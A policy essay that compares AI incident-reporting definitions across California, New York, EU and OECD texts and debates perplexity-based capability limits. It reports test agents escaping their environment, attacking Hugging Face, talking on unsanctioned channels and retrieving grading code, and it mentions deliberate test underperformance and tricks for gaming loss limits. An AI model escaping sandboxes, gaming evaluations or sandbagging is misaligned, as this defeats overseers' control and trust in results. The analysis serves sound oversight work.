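*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

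A developer does not have to report every such risk as an incident. It has to report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four types:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception.

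Only the fourth type can apply before anyone is harmed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four types in almost identical words.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of casualties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds reporting deadlines and a list of risks to assess.

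| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting in force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| **Smallest harm that counts** | One injury for stolen weights or loss of control; otherwise a catastrophe, or none for deception | Same as California | One death, or another serious harm |
| **Named dangers** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Same as California | Code: the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
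| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after establishing the incident or having reason to believe it happened; same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

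Under the code, a developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other serious harms. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

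The three laws are more alike in the dangers they cover than in how much harm makes an incident reportable. All three cover weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, although company policies differ most on loss of control. The laws may cover more dangers than company policies do because a legislator can name a danger without specifying a test for it. The European code also includes manipulation, which resembles the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025.

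### Which text copied which

California's first attempt, SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. They would have had 72 hours after learning of an incident, or of facts that gave them a reasonable belief that one had happened. New York's original RAISE bill used the same deadline and borrowed nearly the same test from SB 1047. The New York State Senate's text of that version defined a safety incident as one giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

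A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with reports going to the Attorney General. Amendments then folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also narrowed some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a later Assembly analysis. Coverage of near misses is weak because legislators chose to remove wider categories they had considered.

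Governor Hochul wanted New York's bill to match California's law. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final definitions are mostly California's, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million from the $10 million and $30 million reported in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

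Here the copying happened through bargaining. The governor could insist on changes because she could veto the bill, but that doesn't explain why she insisted on California's text rather than a new one. Garrett and Weingast's theory may help explain her choice. California's law was the obvious alternative to the legislature's bill because it was already public and complete, and companies were preparing to follow it. It was also weaker than the bill, which would have appealed to anyone who wanted lighter duties.

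The New York legislature kept its 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls this a significant reversal, since the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline. The definitions converged and the deadlines did not, possibly because companies can comply with different deadlines more easily than with different definitions. A company can meet both deadlines by filing within 72 hours, but if the states defined an incident differently, it would have to classify each event twice.

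SB 53 also sets criteria for the yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". California's Department of Technology must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. These criteria closely match the predictions drawn from Schelling about simplicity, visibility and precedent, but they apply to who is covered, not to what counts as an incident.

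### The OECD's common vocabulary

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed common terms for AI incidents but does not require anyone to report them. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to any of four kinds of harm: harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or similar legal protections; and harm to property, communities or the environment. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which covers near misses.

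The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an event, so that databases in different countries can record the same details. Countries can adopt this format even if they disagree about which events companies must report. The format should be easier to agree on than the reporting requirements, because people in the laboratory experiments coordinated best when no option favoured one of them, and the fields on a form burden every company about equally.

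The OECD's four harms resemble those in the AI Act too closely for coincidence, down to the phrase about the "operation of critical infrastructure". The two texts probably had common drafts and advisers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission also seeks consistency with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news reports, in its draft guidance on high-risk AI systems. But the Commission points out in the same guidance that alignment is limited, because the AI Act defines only a "serious incident" and companies do not have to report less serious ones.

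Researchers agree even less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI "incident" is. It counts both harmful events and near misses, but acknowledges that its definition may not be precise enough to put into practice.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties, although it allows that laws or regulations might eventually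 make sense.

Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An internal team then checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

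These are almost the same dangers that OpenAI's policy tracks. The list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, as do the thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies, although California's law includes them. The people negotiating the accord could draw on categories their companies already used. Mascellino notes that the clause on hacking follows more recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

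The accord names subjects to watch but doesn't set the level of capability at which a company must act or the amount of harm that makes an event serious. The phrase "areas like" also leaves the list of subjects incomplete. The accord doesn't explain what makes access "unintended", so it is unclear whether the term covers access that the developer did not foresee but a user asked for, or access that results when a model follows a badly written instruction exactly.

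The accord's vagueness probably made it easier to sign, because it left disagreements unsettled and so both sides could accept it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei, who wants slower development, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success for self-regulation. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the accord may matter more as a basis for later definitions than as a definition itself.

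Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. If the order makes the new usage a focal point, the shared vocabulary will become less clear, because readers will no longer know whether a rule about super intelligence covers a future danger or any chatbot.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

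A hotline for AI incidents between the United States and China needs a shared definition of a reportable incident even more than a domestic law does, because neither government can inspect or fine the other's companies. The hotline only provides a way to communicate, so each side also has to know which events the other would expect to hear about.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The rule covered near misses because the detonation only had to be possible.

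The United States and China have at least one simple line on AI to build on. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That line marks a difference of kind rather than degree, as Schelling would have advised, but it would not help an official decide whether to call the other government about an AI agent that had broken into a foreign company. California's harm thresholds would also be a poor trigger for a call, because a government would want to hear about a runaway cyberattack before the damage reached $1 billion. Even with a well-defined trigger, the other government might not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

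### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

The July 2026 break-in began inside OpenAI, which was testing its agents' hacking skills when they got out of the test environment and into some of Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The incident became public on July 16, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

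| Text | Reportable? | To whom | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful | Office of Emergency Services | Only the deception clause could apply |
| RAISE Act, original bill | Yes, if it had been law | State officials | Models acted on their own and raised the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, final | No; doubtful from 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Not yet in force, then the same test as California |
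| EU AI Act | Probably | AI Office | Whether the harm to property was "serious" |
| EU code of practice | Yes, within 5 days | AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| OECD framework | No duty | Nobody | An incident or at least a hazard |
| White House Accord | No duty to the government | The company's board committee | Unintended hacking, but signed two months later |

California's result is the most surprising, because its law names autonomous cyberattacks among the dangers it covers. But the harm appears too small to qualify, since the break-in is not known to have injured anyone and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. That leaves the clause on deception. OpenAI's own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), also describes five agents that ran commands on the company's research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A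 regulator could call this subverting the developer's controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents used technical tricks, not deception, or that a hacking test is designed to elicit such behaviour. The regulator might answer that the test was meant to elicit attacks on a practice target, not on OpenAI. The clause also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

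California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a filing need not become public and a rival cannot learn from it how OpenAI read the clause. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these may not help much in a year with few incidents. The reporting law may not cover the attack, but the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over it in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

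European law reaches further. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute the Act's reach. One possible reason is that the Act exempts research and testing on models before developers put them on the market. If that exemption covers an escape during internal testing, the Act would not cover the period in which companies first encounter a new danger. OpenAI had also signed the code, which makes its case easier than that of a developer that had not.

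Two lesser incidents show how uncertain the boundary is. Euractiv reported in September, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, a software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers had revealed the episode and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. According to Euractiv, OpenAI had also not reported a third episode, in which agents used a German-language website as a discussion forum. Ten days earlier, Hennis had written in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that OpenAI had reported the third episode. Euractiv's account is more likely to be right, because it is later and draws on its own reporting from the Commission.

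Hennis's legal point holds either way. A dormant wiki filling up with agents' messages killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so it is hard to fit into the Act's definition. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads "serious" narrowly and reports only its worst incidents. The law leaves room for that reading, and other developers may follow OpenAI's precedent. The AI Office has started to push back. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. If the Office publishes its decision, it could set a general rule for AI incidents, as the cassis ruling did for trade.

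### Harm totals and near misses

A harm total is easy to recognise because everyone can agree that 51 deaths are more than 50, even if they disagree about what caused them. But a regulator that receives reports only of catastrophes gets no information from them until the first one has happened.

Suppose AI agents cause ten dangerous events a year, each with a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe. On average, 99 near misses would come before the first catastrophe, over about ten years. A law based on harm totals would produce no reports in that time, while a rule that caught only a fifth of the near misses would produce about 20. But if companies also had 200 harmless malfunctions a year and reported a tenth of them as a precaution, the regulator would have to find two real warnings among 22 reports each year. These invented figures show why even a poorly followed near-miss rule can be worth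 having, and why companies and regulators might resist one.

The existing regimes make little use of near misses. California and New York require developers to report a near miss only if it involves deception, although large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's "reasonable belief" test makes reports due sooner but doesn't widen what counts as an incident. The AI Act does not mention near misses, but Hennis points out that signatories to the European code must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Signatories don't have to report a near miss by itself, but they should include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident, after the harm has happened.

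Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about an event that hurt nobody. To reduce this incentive, the code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". In the earlier example, this would make it less risky to be the only company to report. American aviation offers more protection. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

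Aviation also shows that a near miss can be defined clearly. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts an incident as a near mid-air collision if two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and might have collided, or if a crew member reports a danger of collision. Investigators can check the 500-foot limit, which is a round number, and the crew reports cover cases that the limit would miss.

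The most promising equivalent for AI may be whether a model entered a computer system that the model's operator had no permission to use. I infer this from the incidents of 2026, and no regime has adopted it as a criterion for mandatory reporting.

Whether a model accessed a computer system without authorisation is a yes-or-no question. Computer crime laws already depend on a similar one, and the system's owner can often answer it without the developer's help. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each disclosed incidents of roughly this kind, and the accord's clause on unintended access comes close to describing them. If such access had to be reported, developers would have had to report both the Hugging Face break-in and the four cases that Anthropic has disclosed, without anyone first having to estimate the damage. The rule would not cover a model that falsified safety test results while staying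 inside its developer's own systems, where it had permission to be.

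## Proposals for a common limit based on perplexity, September–December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI began to discuss a limit on how capable a model may become before people can monitor it properly. Unlike incident reporting, the limit would apply before something has gone wrong. They called the general aim pacing, which means slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI proposed a measure in November, and Anthropic answered twelve days later. The exchange resembles the game between laboratories A and B, except that the two companies communicated in public.

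### A call to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

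Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second depended on other companies, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would require government support.

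A limit on the rate of progress also needs a way to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three candidates: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own figures to give outsiders a better view of its work, not to set a limit.

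### The measure OpenAI proposed

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is a single number that measures how well a base model predicts text. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained further to become an assistant.

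Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, and the model gave probability *p*₁ to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. Its log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would have a log-perplexity of (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609)/3 = 0.80 and a perplexity of about 2.2. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

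Pachocki bases his case for the measure on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent tasks. He thinks developers get most of a model's intelligence by training a better compressor, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. A measure of compression could therefore track general ability without anyone listing the dangers in advance, and it would work no matter how much of the research AI had taken over.

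OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) collects the main figures. The second column below gives them as perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
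| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities", not specified |

Each figure is an average over every token in the sample, so the differences are larger than they look. The typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

Recent scores are also falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which leaves rival companies little time to agree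 on a limit.

### Limits with no level

Pachocki said that by the time developers first use models in the 0.68–0.70 window, they should have shared norms for evaluating them and for challenging each other's arguments that the models are safe. He also proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As an example of the progress required, he suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

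He did not say that the window should be the limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that he gave neither a level nor a start date for the first limit. He also left the milestone open. The industry standard he described would specify all of these, so his post was more a proposal to write a standard than a draft of one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea and connected it to the White House Accord, whose signatories had promised to develop common standards. On November 30, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods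 improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They again named no first limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If so, the company had already faced the problem in the game between strict and loose definitions, where a laboratory that adopts the strict definition alone is the only one delayed.

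*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also published in November, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people in control), and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He added that a company that obeys the law should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such liability made the strict definition easier to choose in the earlier game.

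Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number through how they train the model or format the test, and a limit based on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

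The companies had now published two curves but had not agreed on a stopping point. On December 7, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quoted Pachocki telling MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point."

### One text and two token counts

On the day Pachocki's post came out, Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…* that the proposed limit would not mean the same thing for every company. Anthropic's models divide the same text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so Anthropic's models get lower scores and look closer to any fixed limit, even if they predict the text no better.

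Suppose two models have the same total error on a text, 1,040 nats (the unit of error when the logarithm is natural). The first model divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 1,040 nats | 1,040 nats |
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Error per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Below a limit of 0.70? | No | Yes |
| Error per word, for 1,000 words | 1.04 | 1.04 |
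| Error per byte, for 5,200 bytes | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop only the second model, although both predict the text equally well. Dividing the total error by something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of words or bytes, corrects this by giving both models the same score.

Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They were right that the arithmetic was simple. Manheim answered that people trying in good faith to reach a common rule should not leave their rivals to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. This matters for coordination because the first published version of a rule tends to become the default, and whoever wants to change it has to argue for the change.

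The correction also doesn't settle where to set the limit, because the two companies could agree on how to convert their scores and still disagree about which model's token count to apply to the 0.70 limit. In the example, 0.70 on the first model's count is 910 nats for the whole text, or 0.175 per byte. On the second model's count it is 1,120 nats, or 0.215 per byte. Both models score 0.20 per byte, so the first limit would allow both and the second would stop both.

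Tokens may not be consistent even within OpenAI's own series. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) records a concern that the graph does not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn more generally that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity.

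Agreeing on the text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their models on their own private code, so according to oaoage an outsider can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Even a common text would favour the company whose training data most resembled it. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares training methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025 by scoring small models on ten benchmarks rather than by measuring loss. It finds that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data drives this much of the progress, a company's score on any one text will depend heavily on its choice of training data.

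The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related doubt about OpenAI's curve. He pointed out that recent models train on more code, so they may have improved at predicting code in particular. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested open models, whose weights anyone can download, on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, which suggests that Ord's concern matters less than it might.

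A workable common text would probably have to be secret, recent and held by an outside body. If it were public, developers could train on it, deliberately or not. No company in the exchange has announced such a text.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

A limit on perplexity protects the public only if dangerous models would violate it. Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, on which more capable models score higher, gives reason to doubt that they would. These are the figures oaoage reports for OpenAI's models.

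| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

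Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that period OpenAI's models learned to reason at length before answering, and a common limit just below GPT-4's score would have reflected little of that change. Reasoning at run time does not reduce perplexity, so perplexity misses its effect on capability, as training compute does.

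In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall much faster, but two broad capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If it is right, some recent base models predict text much better but gain less than expected when given more tokens to reason with.

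Ivanov tried to measure how much capability a limit on loss would miss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the base model's log-perplexity (adjusted for tokens) and the release date, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores.

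At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress outside pretraining ran at 52% of the full rate (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that, if the result also holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. At these rates, a 20-point gain would take about 2.9 years under a cap instead of 1.5.

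It is uncertain whether the estimate would hold under a cap, because it comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would move people and chips into whatever was still allowed, so capability might grow faster than 52% of the old rate. It might also grow more slowly if reinforcement learning soon stops producing gains on a base model that is no longer improving.

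Kaplan warned about the first possibility, writing that a shift towards reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores and can teach it to pursue the score itself. The agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at finding out how their evaluation worked. But nobody has compared the safety of two equally capable models, one with a better base and the other with more reinforcement learning.

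### How a company could score badly on purpose

A limit on loss gives developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, whereas most tests of AI have to guard against developers making them look better. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a developer cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

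A developer could also evade the limit with a subtler method, by adding a step that takes 5% of the probability away from every prediction and puts it on meaningless tokens. Each *p* becomes 0.95*p*, which raises the log-perplexity by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model at 0.66 would then score 0.71 and meet a minimum of 0.70. It would still rank the sensible continuations in the same order, and the developer could remove the step after the test.

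Perplexity can also mislead when nobody is cheating, because it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a 60% probability on each, so it gets all ten right and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. The second gives the right answer 99% on eight questions and 30% on the other two, so it gets two wrong but has a log-perplexity of only 0.25.

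Manheim accepted that deliberate sabotage would be trivially easy but thought perplexity harder to game than most other plausible measures. That may well be true, since developers can train on the questions in a benchmark, and a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may fail it on purpose. An inspector who could run the base model on a secret text would easily catch the 5% trick, but one who received only a number from the company would not.

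### The case for tracking it anyway

Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible pacing schemes.

Lorica notes that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks of specific skills have become obsolete. OpenAI says it has tracked the score privately since at least 2019. Despite his objections, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could apply a limit after pretraining, before paying for the rest of training or releasing the model.

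A perplexity limit also avoids one fault of compute thresholds. If a laboratory learns to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold may miss the new model, but its perplexity will be the same as the old model's. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considered perplexity much better than compute alone because a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

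Ivanov's estimate can support a limit as well as undermine it. A limit that halved the rate of progress would be better than none, and might even slow progress by the right amount. Perplexity and release date together explain 90% of the variation, so perplexity also seems informative as long as someone keeps adjusting for progress elsewhere. A limit that became stricter each year could in principle make up for gains from reinforcement learning, though companies would find it harder to share than a fixed one.

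The measure is weakest in its connection to particular dangers. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that developers may not be testing for it today. This uncertainty makes any level a guess, but it is also why he wants a general limit, since a list of known dangers cannot include unknown ones. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can have good reason to slow down before a range of scores it doesn't understand even if the choice of 0.70 over 0.73 is arbitrary.

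### Caps on compute, mixed measures and resident evaluators

Stein-Perlman prefers to cap compute. He argues that pacing should restrain AI research itself, not only finished models. If companies stop at a certain level of capability but continue their research, they will keep finding better methods, and capability could jump when the limit ends or when a rival steals those methods. Lorica finds a similar concern in Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train. A cap on a company's total compute would slow experiments as well as large training runs. Like a compute threshold, it would be fairly easy to inspect but would weaken as training methods improved. Stein-Perlman's second choice is a mandatory delay before companies deploy a new model. Manheim would start by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

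Kaplan wants to combine several measures, of which oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to what people fear than loss does. A model that can deceive its monitors is obviously dangerous, whatever its score on a sample of code. Pachocki had also written of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies differ less on this than the headlines suggest.

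A combination of three measures is harder to agree on, however, because companies have to choose three levels and decide whether one breach is enough to stop a model. If a company has a 70% chance of accepting any given level, and its decisions are independent, it has only a 34% chance of accepting all three. Bargaining could raise that chance, because each company might give way on the measure it minds least in exchange for the one it cares about most. But the companies would then be negotiating a joint limit on development, which comes much closer to violating antitrust law than a joint measure does.

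Embedded evaluators could verify compliance with any of the other proposed limits, but they don't determine where a limit should be. Amodei calls them the key step for checking pacing commitments and compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. By his second essay, Anthropic had begun working with them. Such evaluators could run every company's base models on one secret text, report the results per byte and look for tricks that inflate the score. This would address most of the objections about tokens and cheating, but not the objection that models with equal loss can differ in ability.

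### Whether the exchange tests Schelling's theory

The players in Schelling's puzzles could not talk, but in this case one company published a proposal, its chief executive praised it, and a rival responded with data. If both companies eventually adopt a limit on perplexity, they will have agreed through communication, so the agreement will provide very little evidence about whether either could have guessed the other's choice in advance. The exchange is more useful as a test of what effect a public proposal has.

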